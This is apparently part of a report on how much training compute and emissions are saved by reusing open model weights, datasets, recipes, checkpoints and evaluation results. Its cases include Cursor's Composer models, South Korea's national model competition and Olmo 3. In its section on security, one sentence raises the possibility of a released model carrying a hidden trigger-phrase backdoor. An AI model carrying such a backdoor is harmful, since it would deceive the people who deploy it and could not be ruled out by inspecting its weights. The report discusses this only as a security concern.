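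According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2 by first continuing the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many programming tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same Kimi checkpoint and trained for longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute went into this additional training.

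| Model | Base | Later training, relative to the base | Compute or emissions saved by reusing the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, fine-tuned | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Code Llama, 7–34 billion weights | Llama 2 | 26% | 79% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | about 300% | about 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 570% | about 15% |

The last column assumes that the developer would otherwise have trained an identical base model and then done the same further training. The Code Llama row compares calculated emissions, while the others compare compute, and none of them uses metered electricity. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models emitted about 64% more per operation than foundation and standalone models, which they attribute to smaller and less efficient data centres. Part of the gap may instead come from their Tier 2 formula, which gives any smaller run higher emissions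 per operation, whether or not it is fine-tuning.

Cursor's figures show that a serious commercial adopter can emit far more than the 1 tonne from fine-tuning in the earlier worked example. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights for each token, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3. If its pretraining also emitted about 548 tonnes, and Cursor's training emitted as much per unit of compute, Cursor would have emitted about 1,600 tonnes for Composer 2 and 3,100 for Composer 2.5. These are rough orders of magnitude. Cursor would presumably have done most of that training whichever base model it used, so not all of these emissions should count against Moonshot's release. But even if Cursor did avoid a pretraining run, its emissions from developing these models fell by at most a quarter.

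### Whether Cursor would have trained its own base

Cursor had a strong reason to want its own model. The Decoder points out that the company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but depends on their models, which limits how freely it can set prices. More hosted access to those models would not have solved that problem.

Cursor also had the money to pretrain its own model, since a company that can pay for three-quarters of a model's compute can probably pay for the remaining quarter. SpaceX later bought Cursor for $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). But pretraining a model with a trillion weights also takes expertise and many chips in one place, which Cursor may have lacked in March 2026. It announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, only in April, and Cursor (2026) describes access to SpaceX's GPUs as a main benefit of the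 acquisition.

Without Kimi K2.5, Cursor's easiest option would probably have been a different open model. Cursor chose its base model by testing how well candidates predicted the company's own code, what they knew about programming and how efficiently they ran. It also used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models for a smaller experiment. A weaker base might have made Composer 2 worse or required more training, but it would not have forced Cursor to pretrain its own model. Moonshot's release of Kimi K2.5 may therefore not have avoided any training run, even if open models together did avoid one.

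Public release may not have been essential either. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts models and lets customers train them, under an authorised commercial partnership. Publication made it easier for Cursor to find and test the model, but Cursor saved computation by having access to the weights, which Moonshot could in principle have licensed privately.

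Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and says it is using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* puts the figure at ten to twenty times that of earlier Cursor models. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the compute that Kimi contributed is at most 1.5% of what the new model needs.

Despite this later run, Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 may still have avoided a training run in early 2026. It did if Cursor would otherwise have pretrained one model then and a larger one afterwards. If Cursor would instead have waited for SpaceX's chips, using Kimi K2.5 avoided no run and allowed a good deal of extra training in the meantime. Cursor has not published its earlier plans, so either is possible. The later run shows that a company can build one generation of products on an open base and still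 train the next from scratch, while many other developers train from scratch from the start.

### What a causal estimate would need

None of these studies estimates how many training runs open release prevented. To make such an estimate, researchers would have to identify the organisations that could afford a run and find evidence of each one's plans from before the release, such as budgets, reservations of GPU time or applications to use a public supercomputer. Interviews afterwards would be less reliable, because a company that has advertised its model as its own work may not want to admit how much it depended on someone else's.

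Researchers would also need a comparison group that benefited less from the release, or not at all. Meta's licences might provide one. The first Llama models were for non-commercial research only, while Llama 2, released in July 2023, allowed most commercial use. If free weights prevent training runs, new runs at companies should then have fallen relative to those at universities, which could already use the first Llama models. But ChatGPT had appeared only eight months earlier, and companies were rushing to train models for reasons that had little to do with Meta's licence. A simple comparison would probably make it look as if the release increased training, even if it had prevented several runs.

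The number of published models is a poor measure of how much training takes place. A company can train a model and never release it, or abandon a run halfway. A drop in the number of new models on Hugging Face could mean less training or more secrecy. GPU-hours reported by cloud providers would be a better measure, but the providers would have to distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning and from running finished models.

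The estimate of avoided runs also depends on the period it covers. A postponed run looks the same as a cancelled one over six months, but within two years the adopter may have carried out the postponed run on more efficient chips or used the money it saved to train a larger model.

An estimate of the training runs avoided by a single release can differ greatly from an estimate for open models as a whole. Suppose that three suitable open models were available to Cursor, and that it would have trained its own base model only if there had been none. Removing any one of the three would not have led to a training run, so each release on its own avoided none. Removing all three would have led to one run, so together they avoided one. If each developer claimed to have saved Cursor a run, their claims would add up to three.

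## Why many developers still train from scratch

Companies and governments keep pretraining new models even though anyone can download a capable base model, partly because training budgets have grown very fast. Training an old model took only a small fraction of the compute that a new frontier model needs, so even perfect reuse would save little.

### How much an old model is worth

Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, works this out with a simple model. A developer trains one model a year, and each run uses r times as much compute as the last. If the first run uses C, later runs use rC, r²C and so on, up to rᵀC for the newest. Suppose that reuse is perfect, so the newest model benefits from all the compute that went into its predecessors. The total is a geometric series:

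C + rC + r²C + … + rᵀC = C × (rᵀ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ (r − 1)

Dividing by rᵀC, the compute of the newest run, gives the factor by which reuse multiplies the developer's budget:

(r − 1/rᵀ) ÷ (r − 1)

After a few years 1/rᵀ is close to zero, which leaves r ÷ (r − 1). In 2023 Epoch AI took r to be 4.2, so the limit was 4.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 1.3. A developer who reused everything perfectly could therefore reach the same performance with 24% (1/r) less compute.

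More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, put growth slightly higher, at fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models. This lowers the limit to 1.25. The 90% interval for growth is fourfold to sixfold, so the limit is probably between 1.2 and 1.33.

| Assumption | Annual growth | Limit on the multiplier | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips only, spending constant | 1.3× | 4.3 | 77% |
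| Training compute, 2023 estimate | 4.2× | 1.31 | 24% |
| Training compute, 2026 estimate | 5× | 1.25 | 20% |
| 2023 estimate plus better algorithms | 10.5× | 1.11 | 10% |

(Epoch AI prints 4.1 in the top row, presumably because it used an unrounded growth rate.) Reuse would be worth far more if developers stopped increasing their spending, because old models would then account for a larger share of all the compute ever used.

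Real reuse is not perfect. Epoch AI therefore adds a reuse efficiency, α, between 0 and 1:

Aₙ = Cₙ + α × Aₙ₋₁

Here Cₙ is the compute the developer spends on model n, and Aₙ is the compute it would have needed to train an equally good model from scratch. Over many generations, the ratio of A to C approaches r ÷ (r − α). With fivefold growth (r = 5), the ratio is 1.22 if α is 0.9 and 1.11 if α is 0.5.

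Weights also fit only the architecture they were trained in, so a developer that reuses them may have to forgo better designs. Epoch AI represents this with another fraction, β, which measures how much each unit of new compute achieves in the old architecture compared with an up-to-date one. If compute and algorithms together improve by a factor of s each year, last year's model is worth 1/s of a fresh run. Keeping it is worthwhile only if β is greater than 1 − 1/s. At 10.5-fold growth the threshold is about 90%, so a developer that loses more than about a tenth of the value of its new compute would do better to start again.

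While developing a model with 250 billion weights, the South Korean company Upstage compared a new architecture with its previous one in a small-scale test. The new architecture reached a set score on a general-knowledge benchmark after training on 210 billion tokens, while the previous one took 671 billion. On a common-sense benchmark, the figures were 210 billion and 377 billion (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Upstage switched to the new architecture, but only 5.69 billion weights from its earlier model fitted the new one, or 2.3% of the new model's total.

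In a larger test, those weights cut the tokens needed to reach an early level of accuracy from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion. That saving of 8.9 billion is less than 0.1% of the roughly 12 trillion tokens in the full pretraining. The relative advantage was still growing at that point, so the eventual saving may have been larger.

Epoch AI's limit depends on its assumption that a developer trains once a year. If a developer trained every six months while budgets still grew fivefold a year, each run would be only 2.2 times the size of the last, and the limit would rise to 1.8. Epoch AI also assumes that α is constant and that algorithms improve independently of reuse, although it acknowledges that stronger models might help researchers find better algorithms.

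The most important restriction for the claim about open release is that the limit applies to a developer whose own budget grows at the frontier rate. A smaller developer can download a base model trained with a hundred times its whole budget, and its multiplier could then be about 100. The calculation explains why OpenAI would gain little by starting from an old Llama model, but not why a company with far less compute would turn down DeepSeek's model.

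### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation lets a developer reuse what a model has learned without keeping its architecture. The developer trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". The student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text, because a downloaded teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, while text shows only the token that came next.

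Epoch AI cites a 2018 experiment in which a student model reached baseline performance in as little as 10% of the usual training steps. The experiment used reinforcement learning, so the figure may not apply to language models. If it did, α would be about 0.9, but a frontier developer's multiplier would still be at most 1.22, because most of the developer's compute goes into surpassing the teacher model.

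A developer who wants a smaller model that is no better than the teacher could save much more, perhaps most of a pretraining run. NVIDIA's compressed versions of Llama and Mistral models are examples. Running the teacher also uses electricity, which Epoch AI's equations leave out. Distillation does not always rely on someone else's release. Upstage distilled Solar Open 2 from twelve specialist models it had trained itself.

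### Competition, data, language and security

Frontier companies usually have better models of their own than any they can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If a company that publishes open models fine-tunes a rival's base instead of training its own, its customers can get much of the same product from the rival, and it depends on that rival to publish the next version.

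A developer that builds on an open model accepts training data it did not choose and licence terms it did not write. If the base model was trained on pirated books or private records, the developer has no reliable way to remove them from the weights, and with most open-weight models it cannot check whether they were used. This objection is much weaker for a fully open model such as OLMo, whose training data is public.

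Language coverage can also be a reason to train from scratch. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is inefficient for languages that were rare in the text used to build it. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, the tokenizers of global models use 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as Upstage's for the same Korean text. On a set of Korean office tasks, Upstage's tokenizer needed about 20% fewer tokens than the best global one. A model does a similar amount of work for each token, so this should cut the electricity used for those tasks by a similar proportion. A heavily used Korean model might eventually save more electricity than its training consumed.

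This is a good reason to train further on Korean but a weaker reason to start from scratch, because a developer can add Korean tokens to an existing model and continue its pretraining. English also made up more than 80% of Upstage's pretraining mix, so the company spent most of the run on a language that existing open models already handled well.

The security of a released model is hard to assess because its developer could have trained it to behave normally except when its input contains a particular phrase, and nobody can reliably rule this out by inspecting the weights. Pretraining a model domestically removes the need to trust a foreign developer, although the data could still contain something harmful. A government that wants to use AI in power stations or the armed forces may think this is worth emitting a few hundred tonnes of CO2.

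### South Korea's national competition

South Korea made pretraining a condition of public funding. In June 2025 its government launched a competition to develop a national AI model, which was to narrow the field from five teams to two. The target is at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

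Guidance from South Korea's science ministry excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. Each team in the project had to do everything itself, from design to pretraining. The teams had the money and chips for a large training run, so they were among the few adopters that could have replaced such a run with an openly released model, but the rules didn't allow it.

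Disputes began soon after the five teams presented their models in December 2025. The head of a start-up alleged that Upstage had derived its first model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints at a public session on 2 January 2026, KoreaTechDesk reported. The accuser apologised. Critics also noticed similarities between SK Telecom's model and one of DeepSeek's. SK Telecom replied that these were in the code for running the model and had nothing to do with training it, according to Digital Today.

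Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, passed the performance tests, but the ministry disqualified it in January 2026. Its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers a language model can process, used weights from Alibaba's open Qwen model. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), vice minister Ryu Je-myeong explained that a team could use open-source components but had to clear the weights completely and retrain with its own data. Naver argued that the encoder was a minor component and that it had itself developed the parts responsible for reasoning.

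According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the ministry's full definition also requires a self-developed architecture and training process. But Naver was disqualified over the weights, the only component that saves training compute when reused.

Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the government should care less about where a model came from than about whether Korea has the right and ability to modify and run it. His objection is strong because a downloaded model with a permissive licence already gives Korea that control, and its developer cannot take it back.

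Downloading a model does not provide engineers who know how to pretrain one, or guarantee that foreign companies will keep publishing new ones. If the government is paying for those skills, the training run is part of what it wants to buy, and an open release that made the run unnecessary would not help. The rules do not seem to ban all reuse, since Upstage advanced to the final round in August 2026 after disclosing in July that Solar Open 2 contained weights from its own earlier model.

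The competition's aims have since become more modest. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now wants the models to come closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. If the teams succeed, their models will be about as good as ones that Korean companies can already download. The government will choose two finalists in February 2027 and start a separate frontier programme in March, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University has urged the government to consider upgrading existing models and to avoid paying twice for datasets and other resources.

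Each of these runs produces fairly small emissions. Solar Open 2 appears to have taken about a third as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, based on multiplying the weights used per token by the number of tokens. On the same chips and grid, its emissions would have been about 180 tonnes. But the competition leads to several runs, with five teams submitting models in the first round and four competing in the second.

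AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, trained the first models in its SEA-LION family for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, then built later versions on open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. For one of them, it trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 200 billion more tokens, about 2.5% of the 8 trillion Google had used to train the base model.

SEA-LION is better evidence than most derivative models that a training run was avoided, because AI Singapore had already shown that it could and would pretrain a model. But the avoided run may have been small, because AI Singapore's own early models had only 3 and 7 billion weights. Like Cursor, it could also have used a different open base model. The saving leaves AI Singapore dependent on foreign companies for its next base model, a position South Korea wants to avoid.

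### The open models of late 2026

The large open-weight models released in late 2026 compete for many of the same users. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Their rivals include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

Mistral Large 4 is the clearest case of separate pretraining. Mistral states that it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres, even though it already had Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, puts the training time at about two months, or roughly 5.5 million GPU-hours if every chip ran throughout. At an assumed 1,000 watts per chip and a data-centre overhead factor of 1.1, the run would have used about 6 GWh. Emissions would have been about 360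 tonnes on a grid like France's, or ten times as much on one that burns mostly coal.

The evidence that Ergo was trained from scratch is weaker. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes it as an internally developed model with 1.1 trillion weights. Amazon could afford to pretrain a model of that size and probably did, but the description does not prove it, since Cursor could have described Composer 2 as internally developed too.

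It is also uncertain whether Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 each required a new pretraining run, since Moonshot and Z.ai could have built on their own earlier models. A new version number does not always mean a new base model. For example, Epoch AI gives the same estimate of training compute for GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, as expected if they share a base. Of the four models, only Mistral Large 4 can confidently be counted as a separate run from scratch.

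Epoch AI's estimates for slightly older models give a better idea of how much compute open developers duplicate. The table lists one model from each of five open developers, and two closed models for comparison.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 |
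| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 66 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 500 |

The five open models took about 24 × 10²⁴ operations to train in total. If the largest run could have served all five developers, skipping the other four would have saved about 18 × 10²⁴ operations. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the middle estimate of its emissions is 548 tonnes. At that rate, the other four runs emitted about 3,000 tonnes, a third of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

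Even that is an upper estimate for these five, because each developer would still have needed further training to get the model it wanted. All five runs together used about 5% as much compute as training Grok 4 did. The estimates for the closed models are speculative, but the gap is so large that even a big error would not close it. Open developers do duplicate each other's training, but avoiding all of that duplication would have saved much less compute than one closed frontier run used.

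Some duplication results from timing. Amazon released Ergo about five weeks after Mistral published its weights, so Mistral's release came too late to affect Amazon's decision to train. Open developers could avoid this by announcing their plans or sharing a training run, but most of them are competitors and have little reason to do either.

Users also do not treat finished models as interchangeable. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Amazon (2026) reports scores of 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2% for Ergo, 69.5% for GLM-5.3 and 59.1% for Mistral Large 4. Someone who cared only about that score would choose Kimi. Mistral instead advertises European training and "clear lineage from inception to release", which it could not have offered if it had fine-tuned a Chinese model.

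Developers who don't reuse one another's weights still adopt one another's methods. Upstage used none of Moonshot's weights, but it adapted a technique Moonshot had published for handling long texts with less compute. In Upstage's small-scale tests, this technique and a related change to how the model tracks word order together cut the tokens needed to reach a given accuracy by about 17%. That is close to the maximum of 20% that a frontier developer could save by reusing every earlier model perfectly.

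## Sharing datasets, training recipes and evaluation tools

A developer that trains its own model gains little from another developer's weights, but it can use the data, methods and test results behind them. These could save it a lot of computation, because most of the compute in a modern project goes into work other than the final training run, such as comparing data mixtures, trying out settings, restarting failed runs and testing the results.

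### Compute spent before the final run

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives unusually detailed accounts for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's family of fully open models. The models have 7 or 32 billion weights, and each size comes in an Instruct version, which follows instructions, and a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

Morrison and colleagues logged the GPUs' power draw at least several times a second. They multiplied this figure by 1.74 to include the rest of the servers and the network, and by 1.2 for data-centre overhead. The main cluster is in Texas, where the local utility reports 0.332 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

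The whole project used about 12.3 GWh and emitted 4,251 tonnes. Development accounted for 2,757 tonnes, generating synthetic data (text that a model writes to train other models) for 675, the final training runs for 647, and manufacturing the hardware for 172. A developer who reported only the final runs would leave out about 85% of the emissions.

The figure for synthetic data, 675 tonnes, is the roughest of the operational ones. The team generated the data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee, and assumed an average power draw instead of measuring it. It also appears to have used the Texas cluster's overhead and carbon intensity in the calculation.

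Morrison and colleagues leave data generation out of their breakdown of GPU-hours because Frontier's AMD chips are not comparable with the Nvidia chips in Texas. The table follows the order of training. Mid-training is a shorter stage after pretraining that uses a smaller amount of carefully chosen data.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% |
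| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 0.06 million | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples and preferences | 0.37 million | 0.02 million | 93.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 0.12 million | 91.8% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82.2% |

Even in pretraining, experiments took more than twice as many GPU-hours as the final runs. Another team that repeated this work but skipped a quarter of the development would avoid about 690 tonnes of emissions, more than all the final runs produced.

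Some of the compute can't be shared. After the shared stages, preparing the 32-billion-weight Think model used 17 times as much energy as preparing the Instruct model. About 87% of the Think model's energy in this phase went into generating its attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. A published recipe can spare another team some reinforcement learning experiments, but that team's model still has to make its own attempts and learn from them.

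Development's share has grown quickly. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, studied the institute's earlier models, which had up to 13 billion weights. Development emitted 159 tonnes, about half as much as the 312 tonnes from final training and a third of the combined total. The Olmo 3 paper gives development's share in that earlier study as about 50% of total compute, which is too high. The share was about 41% in GPU-hours, the measure used for the 82.2% figure.

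The two totals are harder to compare because the 2025 study, which put the earlier models at 493 tonnes, counted only the power of the GPUs and the data-centre overhead. Applying the factor of 1.74 for other equipment would raise that total to about 840 tonnes. Olmo 3 would then have emitted about five times as much as the earlier models, compared with more than eight times based on the published totals.

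Company accounts point the same way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made estimates for three companies on behalf of Epoch AI:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of operations, using assumed rental prices and chip efficiency. The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Excluding them lowers the share to 12.2%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

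These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so a dollar spent on them may buy less computation and use less electricity. The difference was small for Olmo 3, where development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy. A bigger problem is that research spending also covers basic research and models that a company never releases, and other people's data and recipes would not have made all of that work unnecessary.

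### Datasets

FineWeb, Hugging Face's collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text, shows how much compute a major dataset can require. The raw pages come from Common Crawl, a free public archive, so most of the work was deciding what to keep. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained more than 70 small models on different versions of the data and compared their scores, which took about 80,000 GPU-hours. They used another 6,000 to score every page for educational value so they could select a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu.

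FineWeb took 86,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Olmo 3's largest pretraining run used the same type of chip and emitted about 0.45 kg per GPU-hour. At that rate, FineWeb's emissions come to about 39 tonnes, excluding the work done on ordinary processors to extract the text and remove duplicates. A team that would otherwise have built a similar dataset could save most of these emissions, but they equal only about 8% of the 503 tonnes from training Olmo 3's larger base model.

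A good dataset can also shorten training. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 33.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after 38 billion tokens. Reaching a similar score with Matrix, the next best open dataset on that test, took about 300 billion tokens. This lowers emissions only if developers stop training earlier, rather than training for as long as before to get a better model.

Synthetic datasets usually take more GPU time per token than cleaned web text, because a model has to write every word. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compare the GPU time needed to generate four synthetic datasets, including their own, FinePhrase. The last column estimates emissions using the rate of 0.45 kg per GPU-hour.

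| Dataset | Model that wrote it | Tokens | GPU-hours | Emissions (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | over 4.5 |
| SYNTH | Small fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 | 1.8 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | 158 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | 6.6 |

These figures leave out experiments. For SYNTH, *It's All Training* (2026) gives 6,145 GPU-hours for the final corpus, somewhat more than in the table, and 16,044 GPU-hours including development.

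Some companies generate far more synthetic data. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI produced over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity family of models. That would take about 240,000 GPU-hours and emit 110 tonnes at FinePhrase's speed, or more than 7 million GPU-hours and about 3,300 tonnes at REWIRE's. Generating data on this scale can therefore have a larger footprint than the training run that uses it.

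Sharing a small dataset saves very little. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the cost of making two synthetic fine-tuning datasets at $1,068 and $2,124. Almost all of that was spent on having a model judge the answers, while writing them cost less than $16 per dataset.

*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) makes the usual argument for publishing a large dataset, which is that more users share the one-time computation needed to produce it. Averaged over four models trained on SYNTH, data production took about 1,540 GPU-hours per model, and a fifth model would lower that to about 1,230. But as with weights, reusing the dataset for the fifth model saves computation only if its developer would otherwise have generated a new one.

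The possible saving is also limited, because reusing a dataset avoids only the compute needed to produce it. For one method of generating data, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that data production took 26.7% of all GPU-hours for a model with 400 million weights and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. Someone who downloaded the finished data for the larger model would still have to use the other four-fifths of the GPU-hours for training.

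Some data is also hard to reuse because its developer made it for a particular model. Part of the work on Frontier went into finding problems that Olmo 3 already solved too often to learn from. Different problems would be too easy for a stronger or weaker model, so its developer would have to repeat the filtering. A careful team will also check any downloaded dataset for errors and for harmful material that the original filters missed.

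### Recipes and failed experiments

A training recipe describes the mixture of data, the settings and the order of the stages. It may fill only a few pages, but finding it can take a lot of compute. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures of natural and synthetic text, using over 70,000 GPU-hours on older A100 chips. Work on SwallowCode, a dataset of rewritten computer code, included 15 experiments of 1,580 GPU-hours each, which would have produced about 11 tonnes of emissions in total at the Olmo rate.

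A single result of this kind can save more compute than a shared dataset. REWIRE's developers held that only a large model could rewrite web pages well, and they used one with 70 billion weights. Niklaus and colleagues tested rewriting models with 270 million to 27 billion weights and found almost no benefit above 1 billion. A model trained on text from the 1-billion-weight model scored 15.3 on their tests, compared with 14.8 for one trained on text from the largest. Anyone about to generate 400 billion tokens with REWIRE's method could save about 340,000 GPU-hours, or about 150 tonnes of emissions, by switching to a small model, even without downloading FinePhrase.

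Failed experiments are just as useful to know about, but developers rarely publish them. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's long account of training its SmolLM3 model, says that most reports show only what worked. According to a summary of the playbook, *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, experiments and debugging took over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run. The team also had to restart training after about 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens. A detailed record of such a failure could help another team avoid the same mistake.

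Penedo and colleagues describe a failed attempt to remove duplicate pages from web data, which readers can now avoid repeating. They expected the best results from removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the Common Crawl web archive at once. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, but models trained on the remainder hardly improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the text they had removed was better than the text they had kept, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left five times as much text and produced better models.

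A training recipe may not work at a different scale. FineWeb's test models had only 1.7 billion weights, and most of the tests of filters used 28 billion tokens. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that larger experiments would give more reliable guidance. Niklaus and colleagues checked their finding about small writer models on models of up to 6.2 billion weights, again with relatively little training. A company planning to train a model with a trillion weights on trillions of tokens has good reason to run its own tests before relying on either result.

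Those larger tests also use most of the compute. In the 2025 study, experiments on models with 7 and 13 billion weights caused about 70% of all development emissions. Published results from small models can help a team choose which of these experiments to run, but do not replace those experiments. The Allen Institute's mid-training and data experiments for Olmo 3 used 2.4 million GPU-hours, although FineWeb and many other studies of training data were already public. The institute might have needed more without them.

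Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier can skip experiments. If they can, they would likely spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than frontier companies do. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

Even a clearer pattern would not have shown that openness was the cause, because followers also learn from rumours and from the outputs of closed models. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A company that avoids some experiments may also spend the saved compute on others, which would leave the share of its compute that goes to final runs unchanged.

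There are clear cases of reuse, but it is harder to say how much they saved. *From Base to Reasoning Model*, by the AI company Pluralis, describes training a reasoning model on a single server with SmolLM3's mid-training data and parts of its recipe. This spared Pluralis from assembling its own data. But the experiments and debugging behind SmolLM3 took 160,000 GPU-hours, which would take a server with eight GPUs more than two years, so Pluralis is unlikely to have repeated that work if SmolLM3's recipe had not been available.

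### Intermediate checkpoints

Researchers who study when and how a model learns something need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout its training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its Pythia models for this purpose. The 16 models come in eight sizes and have 154 checkpoints each. For example, a researcher can find out when a model memorises a passage by testing its checkpoints in order. Without them, the researcher would have to train a model and save the checkpoints, which is realistic for the smallest models but not for large ones.

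A checkpoint taken at the end of pretraining also lets researchers test ideas for better mid-training data without repeating the pretraining. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining took about 1.05 million GPU-hours, while each mid-training run on 100 billion tokens took about 14,500, or 1.4% as many. The finished weights would be a poor substitute because they already include the effects of the institute's own mid-training.

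The actual saving is probably smaller than the percentages, since few people would pretrain a 32-billion-weight model just to test a data mixture. Most would test it on a much smaller model or not at all. Studying checkpoints also takes compute. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of the cost of testing models, cites a warning that running a standard set of tests on every Pythia checkpoint could take more compute than pretraining did.

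### Test tools and published results

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A test harness is a program that gives every model the same tasks and scores the answers the same way. Examples are EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect AI, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Sharing a harness saves programming time, but each test still uses as much electricity. Publishing the results saves compute when others use them instead of repeating the test.

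Testing can use much of a project's compute. It accounted for about 500 of some 1,100 GPU-hours in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a study of errors in code completion. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), a project on image recognition, used 160 GPU-hours to train models on one set of wildlife photographs and 4,000 to evaluate them, though training used far more GPU-hours than testing over the whole project.

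Large evaluations of finished models are expensive as well, as these figures from the survey show:

| Evaluation | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 30 language models on 42 kinds of task | about $100,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, once each | about $40,000 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
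| The Well | One new model design on 16 scientific datasets | about $2,400 |

Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps, and their results vary between attempts. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times to get reliable averages would cost about $320,000. The Well takes a lot of compute because it tests each new design by training it. This requires a 12-hour run on each of 16 datasets at five settings, or 960 GPU-hours per design.

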